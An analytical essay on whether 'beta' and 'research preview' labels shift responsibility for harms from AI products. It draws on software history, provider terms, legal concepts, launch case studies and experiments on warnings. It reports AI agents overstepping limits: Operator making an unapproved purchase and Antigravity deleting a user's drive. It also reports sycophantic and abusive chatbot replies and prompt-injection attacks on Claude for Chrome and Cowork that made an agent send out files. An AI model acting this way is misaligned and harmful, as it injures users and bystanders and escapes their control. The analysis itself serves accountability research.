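# Do research-preview labels shift responsibility for harms from deployed AI models?

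## What a preview label says and what responsibility means

A preview label is any wording that presents a released product as unfinished or on trial, such as "beta", "experimental", "preview" or "research preview". Software companies have used these labels for decades. AI companies now put them on chatbots, on models that other businesses build into their own products, and on agents that operate a user's computer. Often anyone can sign up, and sometimes the company charges for access. If such a product harms someone, the company can cite the label and argue that it never presented the product as finished. Whether the label shifts any responsibility to the user or the injured person depends on what the label meant, what kind of responsibility is at issue and who was injured.

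### From closed test to permanent beta

Software traditionally passes through several stages before its maker treats it as finished. In the alpha stage, the developers test it, usually inside the company, and expect crashes and missing features. In the beta stage, people outside the company try a version that has its main features but still has many bugs. The maker may then produce a release candidate, which it will ship unless someone finds a serious fault. Finally, at general availability, the company presents the product as finished and supported for ordinary use.

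The term "beta" comes from IBM, where from the 1950s engineers ran an "A" test before the company announced a product, a "B" test before manufacture and a "C" test before general sale. IBM called trials by customers "field tests", but elsewhere those trials came to be called "beta" tests. The testers were typically volunteers who knew they were joining a test. They reported bugs and often got a free copy or a discount in return.

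Public betas loosened this arrangement. In the early 1980s buyers paid $49.95 for a "pioneer edition" of the word processor WordVision, and in 2000 Apple released a boxed public beta of its Mac OS X operating system. Web services then removed the natural end of the test, because a company can change software on its own servers every day. In his September 2005 essay *What Is Web 2.0*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly named the result "the perpetual beta". He advised companies to treat users as co-developers and watch which features they used. One web developer told him that a major service added two or three features a day and removed the ones users ignored, which meant its users were testing the product whether or not they had volunteered.

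Gmail shows how loosely a company could use the word "beta". Google launched Gmail in 2004 and kept the beta label on it until July 2009, when more than 1.75 million companies were using the business suite it belonged to, according to The Next Web. Google acknowledged on its official blog that the suite had come with a service level agreement, a contractual promise about reliability, since its launch two years earlier, so business customers had that promise while Gmail was still labelled beta. A Google spokesperson told Torrens (2009), in *Google Apps Gets Serious, Drops Beta Tag*, that the company had "a unique definition of the term beta", which amounted to products that met very high internal standards, but a product manager admitted the same week that Google had no consistent definition.

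Google removed Gmail's beta label because it was scaring businesses off. *Gmail drops 'beta' label to woo business customers* (Vanacore, 2009) reported that Google conceded to the Associated Press that the change had more to do with winning customers than with any development milestone. *Gmail leaves beta, launches "Back to Beta" Labs feature* (Coleman, 2009) announced a setting that restored the old logo for anyone who missed it.

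### What the words mean now

Companies have since tried to simplify their release labels. Google Cloud (2014) dropped "preview" as confusing and adopted "alpha" and "beta". In *And then there were two* (2020), it dropped both and brought back "preview". GitHub (2024), the code-hosting service, made the same switch, and its private and public previews differ mainly in whether the company announces them.

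Providers' documents differ on the important practical question for AI products, which is whether a customer may put a preview into production, meaning a live service that people depend on. The table below draws on Google's guide to its Gemini models, Google Cloud's launch-stage definitions, Anthropic's developer page *Features overview*, and Microsoft's November 2026 terms for its Azure cloud.

| Provider | Label | Use in production |
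|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | Preview | Allowed, with at least two weeks' notice before Google retires the model |
| Google (Gemini) | Experimental | Typically unsuitable |
| Google Cloud | Preview | Test environments only, unless Google states otherwise |
| Anthropic | Beta, including "beta: research preview" | Not guaranteed for ongoing use |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Early access previews, including "research" and "experimental" | Forbidden, unless product documentation provides otherwise |

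The meaning of "preview" can change even within one product line. In October 2024, Google's *Experimental models* page explained "preview" as "not for production use", whereas the current Gemini guide permits production use of preview models. According to the guide, developers can also request the "latest" version of a model, which may be a stable, preview or experimental release. People using a developer's app could then be talking to an experimental model without seeing any label.

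### Five messages and four conditions

A preview label can mean at least five things. The most obvious is that the product may fail. Microsoft warns in its terms that preview AI models may behave unexpectedly, carry a higher risk of harmful content and be more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules). The label can also mean that the product will change. Anthropic defines beta largely in this sense, warning that features may change significantly or disappear and that updates may break a customer's software. Developers need to know about such changes, but they have little to do with danger.

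A label may also mean that the product has had fewer checks or has weaker protections. Microsoft warns in an Azure preview agreement of "lesser or different privacy and security measures". But labels don't always mean this, and in 2009 Google's spokesperson claimed nearly the opposite about Gmail. A label can also invite users to help with testing. OpenAI (2022) did this when it launched ChatGPT as a "research preview" and asked for reports of harmful outputs. Finally, a label can mean that the company promises nothing, which the Azure agreement expresses in the standard legal terms "as-is" and "with all faults".

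Companies often combine several messages in one preview label. An early ChatGPT notice, which survives in a user's copy on Scrapbox's *ChatGPT* page, described a free research preview, said the company wanted feedback, warned of false or offensive output, and said the system was "not intended to give advice". These messages help a company to very different degrees. Users who learn that a chatbot makes up facts can check its answers, but learning that the company promises nothing informs them only about its legal position. Saying "we checked this less" is close to an admission, and someone suing for negligence might quote it.

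The label also gives very little information about how the company runs the release. The old closed beta was a real test because it had limited access, consent, monitoring and an end date. A company can release a preview with all of these conditions or none of them.

Of the things a preview label can mean, AI developers have discussed limited access most. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and describes how limiting access can give developers more time. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied the risks with outside partners between releases. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, first offering a version on hosted servers, but the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) leaked after 12 days. Limited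 access also helps with monitoring, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut people off, but it loses most of that control once others can download the model.

On consent, Microsoft's early access terms come closest to the old closed test. Customers may use these previews only for internal testing and feedback, may not share them and must keep them confidential. A member of the public who opens a chatbot in a browser has agreed to much less. The length of previews varies just as widely. Google Cloud says its previews last about six months on average, Gmail's beta lasted more than five years, and Anthropic's definition of beta sets no time limit.

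*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, separates the purpose of a release from these controls. It describes a "research release" as a restricted release that demonstrates research ideas, and says one sign of such a release is that any commercial use would need significant further work. A chatbot that anyone can use for everyday tasks does not fit that description well, even if its maker calls it a research preview. Where a preview does limit harm, the controls are probably the main reason, and a company could impose all of them without the label.

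### Three senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can be a question about moral blame, about legal liability or about accountability inside a company.

Moral blame concerns who acted wrongly and deserves criticism. A frank label may reduce the company's share of blame, since the user knew the risk, or increase it, since the company evidently knew the product was not ready and released it anyway. Specialists were split well before most people had used a chatbot. Solaiman reports that about half of researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced language models, thought professionals should be responsible when others misuse a system they have released to the public.

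Legal liability concerns whom a court or regulator can compel to pay or to change their conduct. In *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted that federal enforcement agencies consider existing law to apply to AI as to any other technology, but it left open how developers, the businesses that deploy their models and others should share liability. Anthropic told the agency that making developers solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress, and Salesforce, which sells business software, argued that its customers are the ones who decide how to use its general-purpose tools. For software generally, the US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy instead called for a law to stop software makers with market power from "fully disclaiming liability by contract".

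Accountability inside a company concerns who decides on a release, what evidence that person must see first and who answers for the decision afterwards. The Partnership on AI recommends that developers set up risk management and ethics review processes that cover, among other things, when not to release a model. A preview label can affect accountability before any harm occurs if staff treat releasing a preview as a smaller decision than a full launch.

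The three kinds of responsibility can easily occur separately. A manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product that it made with great care. A company can win in court and still have behaved badly. It can also pay a large settlement without anyone establishing which manager approved the release.

### Who gets hurt

The label's effect also depends on the injured person's connection to the product. A user may have seen the label and accepted the terms of service, usually without a chance to negotiate them. A business customer has signed a contract, can test the product before relying on it and can pass some of the risk on to others. A bystander has not seen the label or agreed to any terms. Examples are a person whom a chatbot falsely says committed a crime and a pedestrian in front of a car whose driver has switched on a beta feature.

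One of Microsoft's preview terms involves all three. Azure Communication Services is a set of calling and messaging tools that businesses build into their own apps, and its preview versions cannot reach emergency numbers such as 911. The business must warn its users of this prominently. It must also indemnify Microsoft, or cover its losses, against claims arising from this limitation, including claims by third parties. Suppose somebody collapses and a friend tries to call an ambulance through such an app. The business agreed to the terms, and the friend may have seen the warning. The person who collapsed agreed to nothing, and a contract generally cannot take away the rights of someone who is not a party to it. The indemnity determines which company ends up paying, but not whether the injured person has a claim.

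The NTIA points out that people harmed by an AI system may struggle to prove that it caused the harm, or even to recognise that AI was involved. Bystanders in that position are unlikely to know which label the product carried.

### Basic legal terms

Details vary between countries and between American states, but six terms come up constantly.

- Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone else.
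- Strict product liability is liability for harm caused by a defective product, without proof that the maker was careless.
- A design defect is a danger built into every unit of a product that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced, or that ordinary consumers would not expect.
- Failure to warn is a product defect that consists in missing or inadequate warnings or instructions.
- Deception is a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.
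- A disclaimer is a statement by which a company denies a promise or a liability.

People often confuse disclaimers with warnings. A warning tells people about a danger or limitation so that they can act on it. "This step is slippery" is a warning, and "we accept no liability for falls" is a disclaimer. The word "beta" on its own could be read as either, but it is a poor warning and a poor disclaimer.

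### How a label could shift responsibility

There are eight channels through which a preview label could move responsibility away from the company:

1. Users may expect less of the product, and so check its output more and rely on it less.
2. Regulators and courts may judge the company's advertising more leniently because it presented the product as unfinished.
3. The terms of service may give users of a preview fewer promises and smaller remedies than users of a finished product.
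4. In a product liability case, the company may argue that the label was an adequate warning, or that ordinary consumers expect faults in a beta.
5. A jury may assign part of the fault to a user who ignored the label.
6. When a chatbot makes a false statement about someone, the company may argue that no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact.
7. A statute or regulation may exempt products in testing from duties that apply to finished ones.
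8. Inside the company, staff may let a preview go out with fewer safety checks than they would demand before general availability.

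## AI launches framed as experiments

AI companies have often called a public launch a demo, a research preview or an experiment. Companies had released unfinished products before, as Apple did when it launched its voice assistant Siri as a beta in 2011, but the newer labels suggest that the release is itself a form of research. The company has a better defense against moral blame only if that is true, because people accept risks in a well-run trial that they would not accept in an ordinary product.

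### What a real experiment requires

The sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer argued in *Society as a Laboratory* (1994) that modern societies do a lot of research outside the laboratory, because some risks of a new technology appear only once people use it. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel turned this idea into a set of ethical conditions in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience with it to assess its risks and benefits reliably. By this definition, ChatGPT was experimental in 2022 regardless of its label.

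Van de Poel lists 16 conditions based on the principles of medical ethics. One is that the organisers have no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge. They should also contain the risks, scale up deliberately, monitor what happens, and be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. The people exposed should know about it, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. Vulnerable people should get extra protection, and anyone who suffers irreversible harm should receive compensation.

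He wants a democratically legitimate body to approve the experiment, rather than relying on individual consent alone, because a technology also affects people who never chose to use it. No AI company sought such approval for the launches described here. A more modest test would require the four conditions of the old closed beta (limited exposure, informed consent, monitoring and an end date), plus a stated question and a rule for stopping.

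### Meta's two demos

Meta came fairly close to running a launch as an experiment in August 2022, when it opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States. Meta wanted to study how a chatbot could improve through conversations with the public, including people who tried to mislead it. Before chatting, users had to accept that the bot was for research and entertainment and might say false or offensive things. They could decide separately whether to share their conversations for research.

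Within days of its launch, BlenderBot 3 was repeating antisemitic conspiracy theories and false claims about the 2020 US election. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, said the offensive replies were painful to see but defended public demos as necessary. She reported that users had flagged fewer than one in 500 of the bot's messages as inappropriate. That figure doesn't count harm to people outside the conversation. When a colleague of the former Dutch politician Marietje Schaake asked the bot who was a terrorist, it named Schaake, who had not agreed to take part in the demo.

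Meta's next demo, Galactica, was much less like a trial. Launched in November 2022, it was a language model trained on scientific literature that could summarise papers and write encyclopedia articles. Meta warned that such models make things up. Scientists soon got Galactica to invent papers under real researchers' names and to write an article about bears in space, and Meta took the demo down after three days.

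The public found Galactica's faults quickly, but Meta already knew about the main one and had warned of it. A few dozen scientists working in private could probably have shown how serious that fault was, so the launch does poorly on van de Poel's condition that there be no other reasonable way to learn. Meta did stop the experiment, but under heavy criticism and not because of any rule it had set beforehand.

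### ChatGPT's "low-key research preview"

OpenAI launched ChatGPT about two weeks later, on 30 November 2022. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn in favour of more specialised products, but changed its mind in November after those failed to catch on inside the company. Competitors were more cautious. At the time, The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted that DeepMind had held back its chatbot, Sparrow, for security reasons, and that Google was offering its LaMDA model in a test environment.

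OpenAI's team called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview" and had reasons to keep expectations low. Researcher Liam Fedus told The Verge (*Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*, 2024) that it "couldn't even do arithmetic", and his colleague Christina Kim said it was prone to making things up. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release" on Twitter.

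Some of this was real research. In its launch post, OpenAI listed known faults and announced a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. It particularly wanted reports of harmful outputs that could arise in ordinary use, not only under deliberate attack. But its stated aim, to learn about the system's "strengths and weaknesses", was so broad that nobody could say when the research had succeeded. The post gave no user limit, end date or condition for withdrawing the chatbot.

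A cap would have mattered because OpenAI badly underestimated demand. Willison (2023) reproduces an account from The Atlantic in which employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and OpenAI's president reported a million users within five days. "We've been surprised, and we've been trying to catch up," Jan Leike, one of the company's alignment researchers, told MIT Technology Review a few months later. The plan for limiting harm seems to have depended partly on the forecast that few people would use ChatGPT.

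The same account says that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety functions, did not realise the launch had happened. OpenAI had done some safety work, including training the model to refuse inappropriate requests and using a filter for some unsafe content. But a company running a serious trial would normally tell its safety staff when it begins.

OpenAI's board did not know in advance either. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," former director Helen Toner said in a podcast interview (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Fortune, 2024). She repeated the claim in a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (*OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, Daily Journal). Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack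 of communication (*In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. The jury sided with OpenAI (*Live updates*, KTVU), but the case was about whether the company had abandoned its charitable mission.

If nobody expected more than 100,000 users, managers may have sincerely thought the launch too small to mention to the board. That would partly excuse the people involved, but it would also make ChatGPT an example of how thinking of a release as "low-key" can weaken oversight.

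### How the preview faded away

On 1 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI announced a $20-a-month subscription. *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) called it a "pilot" and included a section on lessons from the research preview. According to that section, millions of people had given feedback, and users were finding the chatbot valuable for professional work such as editing and programming. The free version's welcome screen, meanwhile, said that the system was not intended to give advice.

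ChatGPT kept its "research preview" label after paid service began. In May 2023, an IT help page at Western University of Health Sciences, titled *OpenAI* (2023), still told users that "the research preview is free to use." Screenshots from that August still show "Free Research Preview" at the bottom of the free version. OpenAI seems never to have announced an end to the preview, and the words probably disappeared from the site by the end of 2023. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026.

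What users had agreed to also varied. Besides the notice about feedback and errors, OpenAI used its welcome screens, reproduced in Appendix 2 of an academic publication, to warn that its trainers might review conversations and to ask users not to share sensitive information. That is more than most software companies tell people. But *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) reports that one of its authors had a premium account for months and never saw the welcome notice, only a line in small type saying that ChatGPT might be inaccurate about "people, places, or facts".

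### Bing and Bard

Microsoft and Google both used waiting lists when they launched their chatbots. Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, on 7 February 2023, and more than a million people joined the list within two days. A week later, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose had a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Other users posted hostile and threatening replies they had received from the chatbot.

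Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the model and that it had not fully foreseen people using a search engine's chatbot for entertainment. On 17 February it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, then began relaxing the limits within days as it made changes. The company learned from public use and acted on it within ten days of launch, but it had not published a rule for when it would step in, and by mid-February it already had testers in 169 countries. The preview ended in December 2023, when the product, by then called Copilot, became generally available.

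Google tested Bard with outside "trusted testers" before opening it in March 2023 to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain. It called Bard "an early experiment" and admitted in the announcement that the chatbot had got the scientific name of a houseplant wrong. Seven weeks later, Google dropped the waiting list and opened Bard to more than 180 countries and territories. Google expanded access in stages, as van de Poel recommends, but did not say what results would have made it wait.

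### Agents that act for the user

By 2025 preview labels were routine. xAI called its Grok 3 model a beta, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" before publishing a safety report on it. Companies also began attaching the labels to agents, which can spend money or delete files. A warning to check the output helps less with an agent, because the damage may happen before the user checks.

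OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a remote computer, on 23 January 2025, according to the timeline in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of Reddit posts. It was a research preview for American subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan. Operator was supposed to ask the user before buying anything. In OpenAI's tests, it asked for confirmation in about 92% of the cases where it should have.

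Two weeks later Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Without asking him, it bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart and charged his credit card $31.43, including fees and a tip. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and said it was improving them. The sum was trivial, but OpenAI had measured this kind of failure before launch, and the purchase showed how the missing 8% could affect a customer.

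OpenAI ended the Operator preview fairly quickly. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which, according to LIMSWiki, also controls a virtual computer and lets the user interrupt a task. Operator's own site closed the following month.

A Greek photographer lost files while using Antigravity, a programming tool that Google released as a free public preview in November 2025. He was building an app to sort photos and had switched on a mode that let the agent run commands without asking each time. When he asked it to clear a temporary folder, it deleted everything on one of his drives, and he could not recover many of the files. Google told The Register, a technology news site, that it took such reports seriously and was investigating. The photographer accepted part of the blame for trusting the tool but thought Google shared it for building a system with no guardrail against an obviously destructive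 command.

Anthropic ran a more careful trial with Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its model act in a user's browser. In August 2025 it gave the extension to 1,000 paying subscribers as a research preview, mainly to learn how to protect such an agent from prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email so that the model follows them. In Anthropic's own published results, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new defences and 11.2% with them. The company blocked the agent from financial sites and some other risky categories, and advised users to avoid sensitive tasks.

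An 11.2% failure rate is high for a product with access to someone's email, and the people exposed to that risk were paying customers. Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model that November and then widened access. That figure came from attacks Anthropic ran internally, so it doesn't show how much the company learned from its 1,000 users. Anthropic was less cautious with Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer, which it released as a research preview in January 2026. Within days, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a document with hidden instructions could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker. The attack relied on a weakness that another researcher had already reported to Anthropic.

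OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in 2026. Additional monitoring looks for cases where an agent may have misread its instructions, and can pause or stop the conversation so that the user can decide what to do. This protects individual users during a task, but it isn't a rule for when to withdraw the model. The broader release was due within days, which left little time to learn from the first group.

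### Is the public a fair test group?

OpenAI defends releasing unfinished systems as iterative deployment. It releases increasingly capable models, studies how people use and misuse each one, and applies the lessons to the next. OpenAI said when it launched ChatGPT that earlier releases, including GPT-3, had informed its safety measures. There is decent evidence that this approach can work. Before releasing GPT-3, OpenAI worried a lot about political disinformation. In a 2022 review, it reported that the misuse it had not foreseen included spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. A small internal team probably would not have predicted this.

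Gradual release may also give society time to adapt to weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. But that benefit depends on releases being gradual, and ChatGPT's success led competitors to speed up their launches.

The main objection is that the company gets the knowledge and the revenue while other people carry much of the risk. In the United States, federally funded research on human subjects generally needs informed consent and review by an independent board. A company that launches a chatbot with its own money usually needs neither. Defenders can reply that users choose to take part, and that every manufacturer learns from its customers. That is a fair point about adults who try a chatbot out of curiosity, but it does not apply to Schaake or anyone else who was harmed without using the product. A company that wants credit for doing research also has little reason to object when people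 hold it to research standards.

I think much of the disagreement turns on what the company could have learned without the public.

Bing's long, strange conversations were hard to predict, so the case for testing it publicly is reasonably good. The case is weak for Galactica's invented papers and Operator's missing confirmations, because both companies knew about those faults and could have kept testing privately.

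A company can also learn from releasing a model without a preview label. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, because it had made the chatbot sycophantic, or excessively flattering. Users were testing the update even though it was an ordinary change to an established product.

### How the launches compare

The table applies the six tests to each launch as the company presented it at the time. "Partial" consent means users saw a general warning but learned little about what the company was studying.

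| Launch | Stated question | Limited exposure | Informed consent | Monitoring | Rule for stopping | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 (2022) | Yes: learning from public conversations | US adults, no small cap | Yes, for users | Yes, with published results | None published | None |
| Galactica (2022) | Vague | No | Partial | Unclear | None published; withdrawn after three days | None |
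| ChatGPT (2022) | Vague | No meaningful cap | Partial | Yes | None published | None |
| Bing chat (2023) | Vague | Waiting list, soon very large | Partial | Yes | None published; limits added after ten days | None |
| Bard (2023) | Vague | Waiting list in two countries for seven weeks | Partial | Yes | None published | None |
| Operator (2025) | Broad: safety and usefulness of a browser agent | US subscribers to one plan | Partial | Yes | None published | None; closed after seven months |
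| Claude for Chrome (2025) | Yes: resisting prompt injection | 1,000 subscribers | Yes, for users | Yes | None published | None |
| Antigravity (2025) | Vague | No meaningful cap | Partial | Unclear | None published | None |

Anthropic and Meta ran Claude for Chrome and BlenderBot 3 as real experiments, since each company had a fairly specific question and told users what they were joining. Claude for Chrome also had a small group of participants. Operator and the early weeks of Bing and Bard were more like closely monitored, staged product launches. OpenAI collected an enormous amount of information from ChatGPT but put almost no limits on who was exposed to the model in the process. Galactica and Antigravity came with little more than the label and a warning.

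None of the companies published a rule for stopping or an end date, the two features that would most restrict a company once a product became popular. Their launch announcements also included no promise to compensate anyone the product harmed, so an injured person would have to rely on the terms of service or the courts.

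## What labels do to users' expectations and behaviour

A preview label can protect users only if they act differently because of it. They have to notice the label, understand what it means for their task, trust the product less as a result, and then change what they do, for example by checking an answer. If 70% of the users who reached each of these four steps completed it, only 24% of all users would change their behaviour.

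Researchers know more about whether people rely on AI advice than about the earlier steps of becoming sceptical and checking it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI advice, most of them involving errors. Nearly all measured reliance, but only two measured scepticism and six measured checking. When a warning fails, it is therefore often unclear at which step it failed.

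### Noticing and understanding

Some users never see the label, like the early ChatGPT subscriber who went months without seeing the welcome notice. People's own reports of whether a disclaimer affected them are weak evidence. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had people read short advisory paragraphs and rate, from 1 to 5, how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. Paragraphs with a banner at the top averaged 3.26 and those with no disclaimer averaged 3.12, so people apparently report being influenced by a disclaimer even when there isn't one.

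Understanding is harder still, because most people already know that chatbots make mistakes and need to know which mistakes to look for. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on health information with 500 American adults. One group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of a chat window. The others first worked through a set of cards, each describing one risk and giving an example conversation. They had to wait five seconds on each card and then rate how important it was.

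Many card readers wrote that they already knew chatbots made mistakes but had known less about the specific risks. One had not realised how convincingly a chatbot could present inaccurate information as fact. Others drew wrong conclusions from the examples. One thought a privacy example meant that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records. Another, who paid $20 a month for ChatGPT, thought the subscription explained why the examples looked worse than their own experience.

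Users learn far less from the label "beta" than from one of these cards. They would have to guess which of the word's several meanings the company intends, and even if they guessed correctly, they wouldn't know what to check.

### From understanding to lower trust

The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations (*d* = −0.45). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the cards would be less trusting about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the cards had no effect.

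Trust fell most among people who knew least about how language models work, and who had initially trusted the models most. This is encouraging, since these people probably need warnings most. But people who read the card were no more confident than the others about when to rely on a chatbot. Many said they would verify important information, though they rarely said what they would verify or how.

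Zhou and colleagues also made participants read the cards, but no company makes users read the small print under a chat box. Every group saw either the small print or the cards, so the results can't show whether the small print has any effect by itself.

A vague negative description of an AI may not lower users' expectations. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told participants that an AI would adapt the interface of a letter-recognition task and make them perform either better or worse, when in fact there was no AI. Participants expected to do well whichever description they had read, and a replication confirmed that the negative description didn't lower expectations.

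Favourable descriptions of an AI seem to affect people more than discouraging ones. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports two earlier online experiments with a pretend AI, in which favourable descriptions raised people's expectations and their ratings of their own performance but had no significant effect on their error rates. These experiments used artificial tasks, so they are weak evidence about products that people use every day, but they suggest that many people start out optimistic about AI and that a discouraging description does little to change this.

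### A flattering chatbot and three banners

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment on whether warnings change behaviour, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They recruited people who had been in a personal dispute, for example over excluding someone, and had them discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Earlier research had found that this kind of flattery makes people less willing to repair a relationship.

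The final sample was 2,610 people in four groups. One group saw no label, and the other three each saw a different banner that stayed above the chat throughout. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how far they thought they had been in the right and whether they should apologise or otherwise make things better.

The table gives *d* for each banner compared with no banner. An effective banner would produce negative numbers in the first two results columns and positive numbers in the last.

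| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Belief in having been right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human." | No detectable change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| AI that "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two explicit banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. The largest of these effects, −0.18 on trust, means that about 55% of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less than one who saw no label. Neither explicit banner reliably changed how people judged their own behaviour or whether they meant to make amends.

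The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. The most severe banner is unlikely to have increased willingness to make amends by that much, because the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well) stops at 0.09. But the interval for people's belief that they were right includes falls of up to 0.20. The best estimate of that fall, 0.09, is also close to the statistically significant 0.11 fall in trust in the chatbot's performance. The banner may therefore have slightly changed both people's opinion of the chatbot and its influence on them.

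Even so, a fall of 0.20 would be small for a banner that described the exact fault while the user was experiencing it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through feelings that a warning doesn't change, since participants felt as understood and cared for with a warning as without one. People may also accept that a risk exists but think it applies to others. One card reader in the health experiment, for example, reported no personal worry but "concern for others".

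### When a warning changes what people do

A standard warning made little difference to medical students' diagnoses in a trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. The 186 students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other possible diagnosis. Students who saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for students who saw none. However, neither group relied much on ChatGPT, so a warning could not have reduced reliance by much. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

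In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson found that a warning helped on one of two tasks. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars, and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in each jar. People answered alone, saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. A constant notice encouraging people to verify the advice improved their decisions about when to follow it on the logic questions, but not on the jars.

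A likely reason is that people can check a logical argument by rereading it, but can't count beans hidden inside a jar. The participants had also worked out their own answers before seeing the advice, unlike many people who ask a chatbot for help.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they reviewed. Describing where a particular system tends to fail looks more promising, as does citing sources, which makes answers easier to check. A company may still have a legal duty to warn, but if it wants users to behave differently, it should tell them which answers to check and give them a way to do it, and a "research preview" label does neither.

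### Can a disclaimer make people too confident?

A disclaimer could also backfire, because admitting a weakness can make a product look honest. Todkar's paper doesn't establish the claim in its subtitle that AI disclaimers "create overconfidence". Its data are 378 ratings of short paragraphs on finance, medicine and AI, from only 52 people. Testing the claim would require comparing trust in paragraphs with and without a disclaimer. Todkar could have done this, since 99 of the ratings were for paragraphs without one, but broke trust down only by subject and use of persuasive language.

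The claim instead rests on written comments, including one from a participant who felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. Overconfidence also means trusting something more than it deserves, and the study did not measure how much trust the paragraphs deserved. The disclaimer described the AI paragraphs as "general information about AI systems", so some readers may not have thought of them as a chatbot's answers.

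Some people probably do react like that participant. But in the much larger experiment with the flattering chatbot, the explicit warnings lowered average trust.

### The word "beta" itself

No published experiment appears to have tested whether labelling an AI product "beta", "experimental" or "preview" makes people more careful with it. None of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review tested those words. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment that compared two positive labels, neither of which means that a product is unfinished.

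Marketing research on public betas is mostly about how they help a product spread. Mehra and Shrimali, in *Introduction of Software Products and Services Through Public "Beta" Launches*, argue that a semi-finished release lets a company reach early adopters, who then build the market by word of mouth. Jiang, Scheibe and Nilakanta likewise argue that public beta testers can speed up a product's spread after release, and neither argument depends on the label making anyone cautious.

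The label's effect on users would be easy to test directly. Researchers could give two groups the same chatbot with the same planted errors, show only one group the words "research preview", and count how many errors each group caught. An AI company could run this test with its own users.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta

The closest evidence so far comes from drivers using a product with "beta" in its name. In October 2020 Tesla began giving selected owners Full Self-Driving Beta, which steers, changes lanes and makes turns on city streets while the driver supervises. In an email, Tesla warned them that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to keep their hands on the wheel. This was a much better warning than the word "beta" because it described the danger and what to do about it.

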